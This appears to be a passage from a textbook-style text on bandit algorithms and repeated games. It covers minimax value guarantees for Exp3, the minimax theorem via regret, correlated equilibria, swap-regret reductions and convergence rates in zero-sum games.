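Suppose the row player has to announce $p$ first. The opponent can then pick the column that costs the row player most. Mixing several columns would not help the opponent, since an average of their costs cannot exceed the largest one. The row player should therefore choose the $p$ whose worst column is cheapest, and the resulting cost is the minimax value

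$$v = \min_p \max_j M(p,j).$$

A strategy $p^*$ that achieves this minimum is a *minimax strategy*. Its expected cost is at most $v$ against every column. In matching pennies, $p^*$ puts probability 0.5 on each side, and $v$ is 0.5. A player who showed heads with probability 0.6 would have an expected cost of 0.6 against an opponent who always shows heads.

Anyone who knows the matrix can calculate $p^*$ by linear programming and play it in every round. Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, point out that the player may not know the matrix, or the matrix may be too large for linear programming. The opponent may also play so badly that some other strategy would have an expected loss much lower than $v$.

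### Why the opponent is an adaptive adversary

If the opponent plays column $j_t$ in round $t$, the row player's costs in that round are the entries of that column:

$$c_t(i) = M(i, j_t).$$

The opponent can choose $j_t$ in response to the row player's earlier moves but not the current one, because both players move at once. The opponent is therefore an adaptive adversary. In matching pennies, for example, an opponent might copy the row player's previous move. If the player shows heads, then in the next round heads has loss 1 and tails has loss 0.

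A deterministic oblivious adversary is an opponent who chooses all its moves before the first round. Subert (1967), in *Repetitive Play of an Unknown Game Against Nature*, called such an opponent "Nature" and gave a rule for playing against it. In a few randomly chosen test rounds, the player makes a random move and records the loss. In all other rounds, it plays the move with the lowest total loss in past tests. The tests become rarer over time, but slowly enough to keep the loss estimates reliable. Subert proved that the player's average loss approaches that of the best fixed move, whatever sequence Nature has chosen.

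The copying opponent defeats this rule. The player's preferred move can change only after a test, and tests are rare, so the player nearly always repeats its previous move. The opponent plays that same move, so the coins nearly always match. The player's average loss tends to 1, whereas tossing a fair coin every round would have kept it at 0.5.

### The value guarantee

Let $\text{cost}(i) = \sum_t M(i,j_t)$ be the total cost of always playing row $i$ against the columns that the opponent actually played. The best-observed arm is the row with the lowest total, and its cost satisfies

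$$\min_i \text{cost}(i) \;\le\; \sum_i p^*(i)\,\text{cost}(i) \;=\; \sum_{t=1}^T M(p^*, j_t) \;\le\; Tv.$$

The first inequality holds because the lowest of several numbers is at most any weighted average of them. The equality only changes the order of summation. The last inequality holds because $p^*$ costs at most $v$ against every column. The algorithm's total cost is the best-observed arm's total plus the regret, so dividing by $T$ gives

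$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T M(i_t,j_t) \;\le\; v + \frac{R(T)}{T}.$$

This inequality holds in every run and against every opponent. Regret ignores how the opponent would have reacted to different play, but that doesn't matter here because $p^*$ has a loss of at most $v$ against any columns, including the ones that the opponent played against the algorithm.

A high-probability regret bound limits the player's loss in nearly every run. In matching pennies with 10,000 rounds, Exp3-IX has regret of at most about 975 in 99% of runs, so its average loss per round is at most about 0.60. With a million rounds, that limit falls to about 0.51.

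The proof also does not require the game to be zero-sum, so the guarantee holds whether the opponent wants to hurt the row player, pursues its own goal or plays at random.

### Why pseudo-regret is enough

Plain Exp3 has no such protection in individual runs, and its expected regret against an adaptive opponent can grow in proportion to $T$. Its pseudo-regret $\bar R(T)$, however, is always at most $\sqrt{2KT\ln K}$. That is enough to bound its *expected* average cost, because the steps of the proof still hold after averaging over runs:

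$$\min_i \mathbb{E}[\text{cost}(i)] \;\le\; \sum_i p^*(i)\,\mathbb{E}[\text{cost}(i)] \;=\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^T M(p^*,j_t)\Big] \;\le\; Tv.$$

The left-hand side is the benchmark for pseudo-regret, so the expected average cost is at most $v + \bar R(T)/T$.

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues used this argument in *Gambling in a rigged casino* (1995), the conference version of their work on Exp3. They measured regret by what is now called pseudo-regret, which they admitted is "a bit strange" when the adversary reacts, and justified the measure by its use in repeated games.

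In 10,000 rounds of matching pennies, Exp3's pseudo-regret is at most about 167, so its expected average loss is at most about 0.517. Over a million rounds, its expected average loss is at most about 0.502.

Individual runs can differ greatly from this average, as they do against the three-move opponent who exploited Exp3's rare draw. That opponent's moves gave the player's two actions the costs $(0,\alpha)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,0)$. With $\alpha = 0.285$, the minimax strategy plays action 1 with probability 0.222, and the value is also 0.222. Exp3's expected average cost over 10,000 rounds is therefore at most about 0.239. In most runs, the opponent makes both actions free after the first half, and Exp3's average cost is below 0.01. But in the few runs with the rare draw, Exp3 incurs a cost of 1 in nearly every round of the second half, so its average cost is about 0.51, more than twice the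 value. Exp3-IX is a better choice for a player who needs to avoid such runs.

### Playing without knowing the game

Exp3 uses only the number of rows, the number of rounds, the range of the costs and the cost it incurs in each round. It does not observe the matrix or the opponent's moves. The bound does not depend on the number of columns, and Auer and colleagues note that under suitable assumptions the opponent may have infinitely many moves. The cost of a given pair of moves may also be random.

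In Subert's example of how little such a player knows, the player has two moves and is in one of two games. In both games, a "risky" outcome means the player loses either 1 or nothing, depending on a coin toss.

| | Nature's first move | Nature's second move |
|---|---|---|
| Game 1, player's first move | safe | risky |
| Game 1, player's second move | risky | safe |
| Game 2, player's first move | risky | risky |
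| Game 2, player's second move | safe | safe |

In game 1, the minimax strategy plays each move with probability 1/2, and the value is 0.25. In game 2, the player should always make the second move, and the value is 0. A player who doesn't know which game it is in cannot calculate its minimax strategy. Exp3 doesn't need to know the game. Over 10,000 rounds, its expected average loss is at most 0.267 in game 1 and 0.017 in game 2.

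The guarantee extends to games with more than two players, an observation that Auer and colleagues credit to Nimrod Megiddo. The algorithm can treat all the other players as a single opponent, whose columns are the combinations of their moves. The value $v$ is then the lowest average loss the player can guarantee without anyone's cooperation. In a game that is not zero-sum, this may be a poor result, because all the players might do better by cooperating.

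Exp3 needs more rounds as the number of rows increases. To guarantee an expected average cost within 0.01 of the game's value, it needs about 28,000 rounds with two rows, 460,000 with ten and 9.2 million with a hundred.

### Doing better than the value

A minimax strategy protects the player but does not exploit a weak opponent. In matching pennies, a player who tosses a fair coin has an average loss of 0.5, whatever the opponent does.

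A low-regret algorithm can do better than the minimax strategy, because its total cost is close to that of the best single arm in hindsight, which may be far below $Tv$. Suppose the opponent shows heads at random in 30% of rounds. A player who always shows heads then has an average cost of 0.3 per round. Over 10,000 rounds, Exp3's expected total cost is at most about 3,167, or 0.317 per round, while the minimax strategy's is 5,000.

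How much the guarantee improves depends on how often the opponent plays each column overall. If the opponent alternates between heads and tails, a player who noticed the pattern could avoid any further loss. But each fixed row loses an average of 0.5 per round against this opponent, so the bound on Exp3's average loss is still 0.517.

### An opponent who always plays the best response

A more dangerous opponent knows the algorithm and all earlier moves, so it can calculate the probabilities $p_t$ with which the algorithm will choose its next move. It then picks the column with the highest expected cost against them. Since no mixed strategy has a worst-case cost below $v$, the algorithm's expected cost against this *best-response opponent* is at least $v$ in every round. Together with the value guarantee, this puts the expected average cost between $v$ and $v + \bar R(T)/T$.

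An opponent who plans ahead can gain little more than the best-response opponent. In 10,000 rounds of matching pennies, Exp3's total loss averages at least 5,000 against the best-response opponent and at most about 5,167 against any opponent.

Playing against the best-response opponent also teaches the algorithm a nearly optimal strategy. Let $\bar\imath$ be the algorithm's average play, the fraction of rounds in which it chose each row. For any fixed column $j$,

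$$M(\mathbb{E}[\bar\imath], j) = \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T \mathbb{E}[M(i_t, j)] \;\le\; \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T \mathbb{E}[M(i_t,j_t)] \;\le\; v + \frac{\bar R(T)}{T}.$$

The first inequality holds because the opponent's column $j_t$ gives the algorithm at least as high an average loss as any other column would. The second is the value guarantee. The expected average play therefore has a loss at most slightly above $v$ against every column, while a minimax strategy has a loss of at most $v$. In 10,000 rounds of matching pennies, Exp3's expected share of heads is between 48.3% and 51.7%, even though it is never given the matrix.

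Against a weaker opponent, the learner's average play can be far from a minimax strategy. If the opponent shows heads in 30% of rounds, Exp3 learns to show heads most of the time, and an opponent who could predict this would win most rounds.

### A proof of the minimax theorem

In the definition of $v$, the row player commits to a strategy first and the opponent responds. If the opponent has to commit first, the row player's cost is $\max_q\min_p M(p,q)$. The player who moves second has more information, so this cost is at most $v$. John von Neumann's minimax theorem states that the two are equal:

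$$\max_q\min_p M(p,q) = \min_p\max_q M(p,q).$$

The theorem depends on mixed strategies. In matching pennies without randomisation, whoever moves second always wins, so the row player loses 1 when moving first and 0 when moving second. With mixed strategies, the row player's expected loss is 0.5 in either order.

Freund and Schapire proved the theorem from the existence of low-regret algorithms. Suppose Hedge plays $T$ rounds with full feedback against the best-response opponent. Its loss in round $t$ is $M(p_t,j_t)$, the average under its own probabilities $p_t$ when the opponent plays column $j_t$. Let $\bar p$ be the average of Hedge's probabilities over the rounds, and $\bar q$ the fraction of rounds in which the opponent played each column.

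1. The strategy $\bar p$ is only one of the row player's options, so its worst-case cost is at least as high as the best possible one:
$$\min_p\max_q M(p,q) \le \max_j M(\bar p,j).$$
2. The cost of $\bar p$ against a column is the average of the costs of the $p_t$. It can only increase if the opponent may choose a different column in each round:
$$\max_j M(\bar p,j) = \max_j\frac1T\sum_t M(p_t,j) \le \frac1T\sum_t\max_j M(p_t,j).$$
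3. The best-response opponent does exactly that, so the right-hand side equals Hedge's average cost, $\frac1T\sum_t M(p_t,j_t)$.
4. Hedge has low regret:
$$\frac1T\sum_t M(p_t,j_t) \le \min_i\frac1T\sum_t M(i,j_t) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln K}{2T}}.$$
5. The average cost of row $i$ over the opponent's columns is $M(i,\bar q)$. The lowest of these costs is the row player's best reply to $\bar q$, which is only one of the strategies that the opponent could commit to:
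$$\min_i M(i,\bar q) = \min_p M(p,\bar q) \le \max_q\min_p M(p,q).$$

Together, these steps give

$$\min_p\max_q M(p,q) \;\le\; \max_q\min_p M(p,q) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln K}{2T}}.$$

The two game values do not depend on $T$, and the last term tends to zero as $T$ grows, so the left-hand value cannot exceed the right-hand one. The opposite inequality holds because moving second is never a disadvantage, which completes the proof. The argument isn't circular, because the proof of Hedge's regret bound does not use game theory.

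With Hedge, a regret bound for fixed tables would be enough for step 4. Neither Hedge's probabilities nor the opponent's replies depend on Hedge's draws, so one could calculate the whole sequence of columns before the first round. With Exp3 instead, the columns depend on its draws, so the proof needs a bound against adaptive adversaries. A pseudo-regret bound is enough if one averages all the quantities over runs.

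The theorem also shows that no algorithm can guarantee an average cost below $v$. The opponent has a mixed strategy $q^*$ against which every row costs at least $v$ on average, and it can play that strategy in every round.

### From known to unknown games

Hannan, who proposed Follow the Perturbed Leader, and David Blackwell each found a method for low-regret play in the 1950s, decades before Exp3. According to Subert, both assumed that the player knows the game and sees the opponent's move after each round.

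Blackwell's method came from a more general problem, in which each round's cost is a list of numbers instead of a single number. He asked which sets the row player can force the average of these lists to approach. His *approachability theorem* covers closed convex sets, which contain their boundary and the line segment between any two of their points. The player can approach such a set if and only if it can approach every half-space that contains the set.

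*Prediction, Learning, and Games* derives low regret from a construction by Blackwell. Each round produces a list with one entry per row $k$, equal to the player's loss minus the loss row $k$ would have given. The player wants the long-run average of every entry to be zero or below. A row's regret is the sum of its entries so far, and under Blackwell's construction the player chooses each row with probability proportional to its regret, ignoring rows whose regret is negative. Suppose a player of matching pennies has lost 60 in 100 rounds, and would have lost 45 by always showing heads or 55 by always showing tails. The regrets are 15 and 5, so the player shows heads in the next round with probability 0.75.

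To see why the rule works, let $a_k$ be the positive part of the regret for row $k$. With $p(k) = a_k/\sum_i a_i$, every column $j$ satisfies

$$\sum_k a_k\big(M(p,j) - M(k,j)\big) = 0.$$

So on average, a round does not push the regrets further in the direction they already point. The sum of the squared positive regrets therefore grows by at most $K$ per round on average, and the expected regret after $T$ rounds is at most $\sqrt{KT}$. The rule needs the costs of all rows, so it does not work with bandit feedback.

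Subert showed that a player need not know the game, but only against an opponent who fixes its moves in advance. In 1968, Baños proved a result for opponents who react. A player who knows only its own moves and losses can, in the long run, keep its average loss at or below the value of the game with probability 1, even if the opponent knows the game and sees everything the player does. The player uses each mixed strategy for a whole block of rounds, and the blocks get longer over time. With two moves, for example, they can last 1, 4, 9 and 16 rounds, and so on. Megiddo published another method in 1980.

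Auer and colleagues called both methods "extremely inefficient" and replaced them with Exp3. In 1995, they proved that the gap between the player's expected average payoff and the value of the game shrinks at least as fast as $T^{-1/3}$. They improved the rate to $T^{-1/2}$ in their 2002 journal paper. The table shows the guaranteed gap in matching pennies.

| | 10,000 rounds | 1,000,000 rounds |
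|---|---|---|
| Exp3, 1995 analysis | 0.123 | 0.027 |
| Exp3, 2002 analysis | 0.031 | 0.0031 |
| Exp3 without exploration | 0.017 | 0.0017 |

The improvement came mostly from the proof. The 1995 analysis, like the crude analysis of Exp4, used only the largest possible size of a fake reward, while the 2002 analysis used the average squared fake reward.

The 1995 version let the adversary react to the player from the start, while the 2002 journal version fixes all rewards in advance and allows reactions only in its section on games. In that section, Auer and colleagues leave it to the reader to check that all their results still hold, which they call "easy but lengthy". Dani and Hayes later found payouts showing that, for Exp3, the bound still holds only if it refers to pseudo-regret. The result for unknown games is not affected, because its proof uses only pseudo-regret.

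## What happens when every player has low regret?

If both players of a repeated zero-sum game have low regret, their average play approaches a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only its own. Each player adjusts to the other's past moves, so each is an adaptive adversary for the other. In games that are not zero-sum, low regret leads to a weaker kind of equilibrium. The moves themselves don't have to converge in either case.

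### Average play in a zero-sum game

In round $t$ the row player pays $M(i_t,j_t)$ and the column player receives it. The row player's regret $R$ is defined as before. The column player collects rewards, so its regret $R'$ is the extra reward it would have had from its best fixed column:

$$R = \sum_t M(i_t,j_t) - \min_i \sum_t M(i,j_t), \qquad R' = \max_j \sum_t M(i_t,j) - \sum_t M(i_t,j_t).$$

When we add the two regrets, the total cost cancels. Let $\bar\imath$ and $\bar\jmath$ be the players' average play. The total cost of row $i$ against the columns that occurred is $T\,M(i,\bar\jmath)$, and the total reward of column $j$ is $T\,M(\bar\imath,j)$, so

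$$\max_j M(\bar\imath,j) - \min_i M(i,\bar\jmath) = \frac{R+R'}{T}.$$

The left-hand side is the *duality gap*. The cost $M(\bar\imath,\bar\jmath)$ lies between its two terms, so the gap is the sum of what the column player could gain against $\bar\imath$ and what the row player could save against $\bar\jmath$. Both amounts are nonnegative, so each is at most $(R+R')/T$. Average play is therefore an approximate Nash equilibrium with error $(R+R')/T$.

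If each player has regret 400 over 10,000 rounds, the error is 0.08. In matching pennies, the duality gap is how far the row player's share of heads is from 50% plus how far the column player's share is from 50%. The shares could be 54% and 46%, or 58% and 50%, but not both 58%. The average cost is also close to the minimax value $v$, because it lies between $v - R'/T$ and $v + R/T$, which here are 0.46 and 0.54.

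### Expected play and play as it occurred

The equation for the duality gap holds in every run, using that run's regrets. The kind of regret bound the players have determines what the equation implies about their average play.

Pseudo-regret bounds are enough to bound the duality gap of the players' *expected* average play. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback* (Ito, Luo and colleagues, 2025) shows that the duality gap of $\mathbb{E}[\bar\imath]$ and $\mathbb{E}[\bar\jmath]$ equals the sum of the two pseudo-regrets divided by $T$. If both players run Exp3 with 10 actions for 10,000 rounds, each pseudo-regret is at most 679, so the gap is at most 0.14.

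But expected average play is an average over possible runs, and it can be far from the average play in every one of them. Suppose each player of matching pennies tosses a private coin before the first round and then shows that side in every round. Each player's expected share of heads is 50%, so expected average play is an exact equilibrium, and both pseudo-regrets are 0. In every run, however, one player loses every round and has a regret of $T$, and the average play has a duality gap of 1, the largest possible. Farina warns that pseudo-regret guarantees do not in general establish convergence to equilibria.

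A bound on expected regret limits the duality gap of the actual play, averaged over runs. With 10 actions and a million rounds, each player's expected regret under Exp3-IX is at most about 16,100, so the gap averages at most 0.032. Unlike regret, the gap is never negative, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds 0.32 in at most 10% of runs.

High-probability bounds give a much better result. Each player's regret is at most about 21,400 in 99% of runs, so in at least 98% of runs both bounds hold and the gap is at most 0.043.

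### Coarse correlated equilibrium

In a game that is not zero-sum, the players' costs do not cancel. Suppose two couriers try to meet every day to exchange parcels, either at a station or in a park. Each can reach the station directly or by a detour that adds 0.1 to the cost. If they miss each other, each has a cost of 0.9.

| A courier's own move | Other goes direct | Other takes detour | Other goes to park |
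|---|---|---|---|
| Direct to station | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Detour to station | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Park | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

Over 9,000 days, the two couriers make the same move as each other every day. They go direct on 3,000 days, take the detour on 3,000, and go to the park on 3,000. Each has a total loss of 300. The best fixed move, always going direct, would have given a loss of 2,700, so each has a regret of −2,400.

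However, their average play is not an equilibrium. If each courier independently chose each move with probability 1/3, the expected cost would be 0.43 a day, and a courier could reduce it to 0.3 by always going direct. The couriers do well because their choices are correlated, and averaging each courier's play separately discards that correlation.

A *coarse correlated equilibrium* describes joint play. A coordinator draws a combination of moves from a distribution $\sigma$ and recommends to each player its part. Before hearing the recommendation, each player decides whether to follow it or to play some fixed move instead. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium with error $\epsilon$ if, for every player and every fixed move $i_0$,

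$$\mathbb{E}_{(i,j)\sim\sigma}[c(i,j)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{(i,j)\sim\sigma}[c(i_0,j)] + \epsilon,$$

where $c$ is that player's cost and $j$ stands for the moves of all the others. Slivkins prints this condition with the inequality reversed, as $\ge$ and $-\epsilon$. That form is correct for rewards. For costs, it would admit distributions under which every player would rather deviate.

Low regret leads directly to such an equilibrium. Let $\bar\sigma$ be the fraction of rounds in which each combination of moves occurred. Under $\bar\sigma$, following the recommendation costs a player its actual average cost, and deviating to $i_0$ costs the average of that row against the others' actual moves. The difference is

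$$\frac1T\Big(\sum_t c(i_t,j_t) - \sum_t c(i_0,j_t)\Big) \;\le\; \frac{R}{T}.$$

The error is therefore at most the largest regret of any player, divided by $T$. If every player has a regret of 400 over 10,000 rounds, this bound is 0.04. The argument works for any number of players.

A Nash equilibrium requires the players to choose independently, and low regret does not ensure this. According to *From External to Swap Regret 2.0* (Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2023), computing Nash equilibria is intractable even in games with finitely many moves. If efficient low-regret algorithms always reached a Nash equilibrium quickly, they would make this computation tractable.

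A coarse correlated equilibrium can also include clearly bad moves. The couriers take the detour on a third of all days, although going direct is cheaper whatever the other courier does. Their joint play still meets the condition, because the condition compares each courier's play only with making the same move on all 9,000 days.

### Swap regret and correlated equilibrium

*Swap regret* compares the algorithm with what it would have paid if it had replaced each action by another according to a fixed rule. A rule is a function $F$ from actions to actions, and

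$$R_{\text{swap}}(T) = \max_F \sum_{t=1}^T \big(c_t(a_t) - c_t(F(a_t))\big).$$

The best rule for a courier replaces the detour with the direct road and changes nothing else. It saves 0.1 on each of 3,000 days, so the swap regret is 300 even though the ordinary regret is −2,400. Swap regret is never smaller than ordinary regret, because $F$ may map every action to the same one.

*Internal regret* is closely related to swap regret but allows only one action to be replaced with another. Blum and Mansour's *From External to Internal Regret* gives the example "every time you bought IBM, you should have bought Microsoft instead". Swap regret is at most $K$ times internal regret.

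Low swap regret leads to a *correlated equilibrium*, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. In this equilibrium, each player hears its recommendation *before* deciding whether to follow it, and still has no reason to deviate. The proof is the same as for coarse correlated equilibrium, with $F(i)$ in place of $i_0$, and the error is the largest swap regret divided by $T$. For the couriers, the error is 300/9,000, or 0.033.

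### Blum and Mansour's reduction

Blum and Mansour turn any algorithm with low regret into one with low swap regret by running $K$ copies of it, one for each action. Copy $i$ learns what the combined algorithm should play in place of action $i$.

1. Each copy $i$ proposes a distribution $q_i$ over the $K$ actions.
2. The algorithm finds probabilities $p$ that satisfy $p(a) = \sum_i p(i)\,q_i(a)$ for every action $a$.
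3. It draws its action from $p$ and observes all the costs.
4. It passes each copy $i$ the costs $p(i)\,c_t(a)$.

The equation in step 2 makes drawing an action from $p$ equivalent to picking copy $i$ with probability $p(i)$ and then drawing from that copy's proposal. The equation always has a solution because it defines $p$ as a stationary distribution of the Markov chain that moves from $i$ to $a$ with probability $q_i(a)$.

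Suppose there are two actions, and the copies output $q_1 = (0.9, 0.1)$ and $q_2 = (0.4, 0.6)$. Then $p = (0.8, 0.2)$, because $0.8\times0.9 + 0.2\times0.4 = 0.8$. If the true losses are 1 and 0, copy 1 receives the losses $(0.8, 0)$ and copy 2 receives $(0.2, 0)$. The copies' expected losses under their own distributions are $0.72$ and $0.08$, which add up to the algorithm's expected loss of $0.8$.

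The copies' costs always add up in this way, and the proof depends on it. Let $R_i$ be a bound on copy $i$'s regret. Comparing that copy with the action $F(i)$ gives

$$\sum_t p_t(i)\sum_a q_{i,t}(a)\,c_t(a) \;\le\; \sum_t p_t(i)\,c_t(F(i)) + R_i.$$

When we sum over all copies, the left-hand side becomes the algorithm's expected cost, and the first term on the right becomes its expected cost after the replacements. This is true for every $F$, so the swap regret, measured under the probabilities $p_t$, is at most $\sum_i R_i$.

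Each copy's costs depend on the other copies' proposals. If copy 2 had proposed $(0.1, 0.9)$, $p$ would have been $(0.5, 0.5)$, and copy 1 would have received a cost of 0.5 for action 1 instead of 0.8. Copy 2's proposal depends on the costs it received earlier, which depended on copy 1's earlier proposals. So each copy's costs depend on its own earlier proposals, even if the true costs are fixed in advance.

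Hedge's bound covers such costs because it holds for every sequence of non-negative costs. With full feedback, a bound for cost tables fixed in advance would also be enough, since each copy's probabilities depend only on past costs. With bandit feedback, the costs also depend on the algorithm's random draws, so the copies need a guarantee against adaptive adversaries.

Hedge's second-order bound also shows how large the swap regret can be. Copy $i$'s costs are at most $p_t(i)$, so its average squared cost in a round is at most $p_t(i)^2$, which is no more than $p_t(i)$. These numbers sum to 1 over the copies. If all copies use the same $\eta$, the bounds add up to

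$$\frac{K\ln K}{\eta} + \frac{\eta}{2}T,$$

and the best $\eta$ gives a swap regret of at most $\sqrt{2KT\ln K}$. With 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, this is about 679, whereas Hedge's ordinary regret is at most 215. Random draws add an error of the same order, $\sqrt{KT\ln K}$, if one measures swap regret by the actions actually drawn.

### Swap regret under bandit feedback

With bandit feedback, the algorithm draws its action from $p$, so a copy may receive the cost of an action that it would almost never have chosen. Blum and Mansour solve this by rescaling the feedback, and obtain a swap regret of order $K\sqrt{KT\ln K}$.

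Ito found a simpler method in *A Tight Lower Bound and Efficient Reduction for Swap Regret* (2020). The algorithm draws a copy $i$ with probability $p(i)$, then draws the action from that copy's proposal and gives the feedback to that copy only. Each copy now receives the losses of actions drawn from its own proposal, so any bandit algorithm can serve as the copy.

Suppose the copies run Exp3 with the same $\eta$, and copy $i$ is active in $T_i$ rounds. Its pseudo-regret is at most $\frac{\ln K}{\eta} + \frac{\eta}{2}K\,\mathbb{E}[T_i]$. The $T_i$ add up to $T$, so the total is at most

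$$\frac{K\ln K}{\eta} + \frac{\eta}{2}KT,$$

which is $K\sqrt{2T\ln K}$ for the best $\eta$. With 10 actions and a million rounds, this is about 21,500, or 0.021 per round. Replacing Exp3 with Audibert and Bubeck's algorithm removes the logarithm.

| | Feedback | Order of swap regret | Kind of guarantee against adaptive adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blum and Mansour | full | $\sqrt{KT\ln K}$ | measured under $p_t$ |
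| Blum and Mansour | bandit | $K\sqrt{KT\ln K}$ | pseudo-regret |
| Ito | bandit | $K\sqrt T$ | pseudo-regret |

"Pseudo-regret" here means that the bound applies to each replacement rule separately, on average over runs, so it establishes a correlated equilibrium only for the expected distribution of joint play. For the actual play in a single run, *V-Learning* (2021), a paper on multi-step games, proves a bound of order $K\sqrt{T\ln(K/\delta)}$ that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$.

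Slivkins describes the known algorithmic bounds as results for oblivious adversaries, but Ito's model explicitly lets the costs depend on the player's earlier actions. Some newer results do apply only to oblivious adversaries. For example, *Efficient Swap Regret Minimization in Combinatorial Bandits* (2026) assumes that the adversary chooses all rewards in advance, so its guarantee does not cover a game against other learners.

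Ito also proved that an adaptive adversary can force a swap regret of order $\sqrt{KT\ln K}$ when $K$ is large and $T$ lies in a certain range. The adversary, which Blum and Mansour designed, sets the costs of half the actions by coin tosses and gives the other half a cost of 1/2. After the algorithm has played an action $8T/K$ times, that action always costs 1. The algorithm therefore has to spread its play over many actions, each for about $T/K$ rounds. For each of these actions, some other action has, by luck, a total cost about $\sqrt{(T/K)\ln K}$ lower over the same rounds. Over $K$ actions, this adds up to $\sqrt{KT\ln K}$. The reduction matches this order with full feedback, but a gap of about $\sqrt K$ remains with bandit feedback.

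Dagan and colleagues showed that even a randomised oblivious adversary, which does not react to the player's actions, can force any algorithm to need many rounds before its average swap regret falls to $\epsilon$. The number needed is the smaller of about $K/\epsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors, and a number exponential in a power of $1/\epsilon$. For the exponential case, they also gave a construction that turns an algorithm with average regret $\epsilon$ after $m$ rounds into one with average swap regret of at most $\epsilon + 1/d$ after $m^d$ rounds, with full feedback and against any adaptive adversary.

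With a million actions, Hedge reaches an average regret of 0.1 in about 691 rounds. For $d=2$, the construction reaches an average swap regret of 0.6 in about 480,000 rounds, while the bound for Blum and Mansour's reduction guarantees this after 77 million. For $d=10$, the construction reaches 0.2 in about $10^{28}$ rounds, compared with 690 million under the reduction's bound. The construction is therefore better only when a large error is acceptable. A version for bandit feedback needs about $K$ rounds for any constant error, up to logarithmic factors, while Ito's bound gives about $K^2$.

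### How fast average play converges

When both players in a zero-sum game use bandit algorithms with regret of order $\sqrt T$, the duality gap of their average play shrinks at a rate of $T^{-1/2}$. If each player sees only its own noisy payoff, no algorithm can improve on this rate in every game.

In 2018, Chen-Yu Wei and Haipeng Luo obtained a rate of $T^{-3/4}$, up to logarithmic factors, for two players who both run a specially designed algorithm. Slivkins lists their result under bandit feedback, but Ito and colleagues count it among results that relax the feedback model, and that relaxation explains how the rate can be faster than $T^{-1/2}$.

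Another way to converge faster is to exploit games that are easier than the worst case. Ito and colleagues let both players run Tsallis-INF, which uses fake costs as Exp3 does but converts them into probabilities by a different formula. Each player's pseudo-regret is then at most of order

$$c_1\ln T + \sqrt{c_2 T},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the game. If the game has a pure equilibrium, in which each player always makes the same move, $c_2$ is zero. Each player then faces an opponent who increasingly repeats one move, so its problem resembles a bandit problem with fixed average costs. Between 10,000 and a million rounds, $\sqrt T$ grows tenfold, while $\ln T$ grows by half.

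In other games, $c_2$ depends on how many moves the players use in equilibrium. If both players have 100 moves but each mixes only two of them in equilibrium, the $\sqrt T$ term is about ten times smaller than in the general bound. Against an arbitrary opponent, the pseudo-regret of Tsallis-INF is still at most of order $\sqrt{KT}$.

*Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback* (2025) also studies pure equilibria. Its algorithm discards pairs of moves that cannot be the equilibrium and has expected regret of order $\ln(T\Delta^2)/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ measures how much worse the other pairs are. With $\Delta = 0.1$ and $T$ = one million rounds, this is about 92, compared with 1,000 for $\sqrt T$, ignoring constants.

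### The moves themselves may not converge

Average play can approach an equilibrium while the players' current strategies move away from it. Suppose both players of matching pennies run Hedge with $\eta = 0.1$, and each sees the expected costs of heads and tails. The row player, who pays when the coins match, starts by showing heads with probability 0.6, and the column player starts with probability 0.5. The column player learns to show heads more often, the row player then shifts to tails, and the column player follows. Both probabilities swing around 0.5, repeating about every 125 rounds, and the swings grow. After one cycle, the row player's probability of heads peaks at about 0.62.

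Players who want an equilibrium strategy can use the average of their strategies over all rounds, but averaging is hard when a neural network represents the strategy. It also does not help players who need to play well while they are still learning. Researchers therefore study *last-iterate convergence*, which requires the duality gap of the players' current probabilities to shrink.

Fiegel, Menard and colleagues proved in *The Harder Path* (2025) that this is slower under bandit feedback if the players cannot see each other's moves. Their proof uses a game with the following average costs for the row player, where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive or negative number.

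| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | $2/3 - \varepsilon$ | $1/3 + \varepsilon$ |
| Row 2 | $1/3$ | $2/3$ |

The column player should always mix its moves equally, while the row player should play row 1 with probability 0.59 if $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and 0.43 if $\varepsilon = -0.05$. But when the column player mixes equally, both rows have an average loss of exactly 1/2 for any $\varepsilon$, so the row player cannot learn which game it is in.

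If the column player plays column 1 with probability $1/2+\delta$, the value of $\varepsilon$ changes the average cost of row 1 by $2\delta\varepsilon$. Detecting this change takes about $1/(\delta\varepsilon)^2$ rounds. If the duality gap has to be at most $f$ in every round, then $\delta$ can be at most about $f$, and the row player has to detect an $\varepsilon$ of about size $f$. This requires $T \ge 1/f^4$, so $f$ cannot be smaller than about $T^{-1/4}$.

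If only the *expected* gap has to be small, the column player can deviate a lot in a fraction $f$ of the rounds and mix equally in the rest. The row player then learns from about $fT$ useful rounds and needs $fT \ge 1/f^2$, so the limit improves to $T^{-1/3}$.

Fiegel and colleagues reach the $T^{-1/3}$ rate by having both players explore with probability $t^{-1/3}$ in round $t$, using one round of Exp3-IX. Otherwise, both play the average strategies from their exploring rounds. After $t$ rounds they have explored about $t^{2/3}$ times, so the gap of their averages is about $t^{-1/3}$, and exploration adds about the same amount to the gap. But the players must explore in the same rounds, so they have to share a random number before the game starts.

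Earlier algorithms guaranteed a gap of order $t^{-1/8}$, and later $t^{-1/5}$, with high probability. *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that reaches $t^{-1/4}$, up to logarithmic factors, in every round, without a shared random number or a known $T$. The algorithm adds a penalty, which weakens over time, to keep every move's probability well above zero.

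| | Best rate | After a million rounds, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| Average play | $T^{-1/2}$ | 0.001 |
| Current strategies, moves hidden, expected gap | $T^{-1/3}$ | 0.01 |
| Current strategies, moves hidden, high probability | $T^{-1/4}$ | 0.032 |
| Current strategies, moves visible, high probability | $T^{-1/2}$ | 0.001 |

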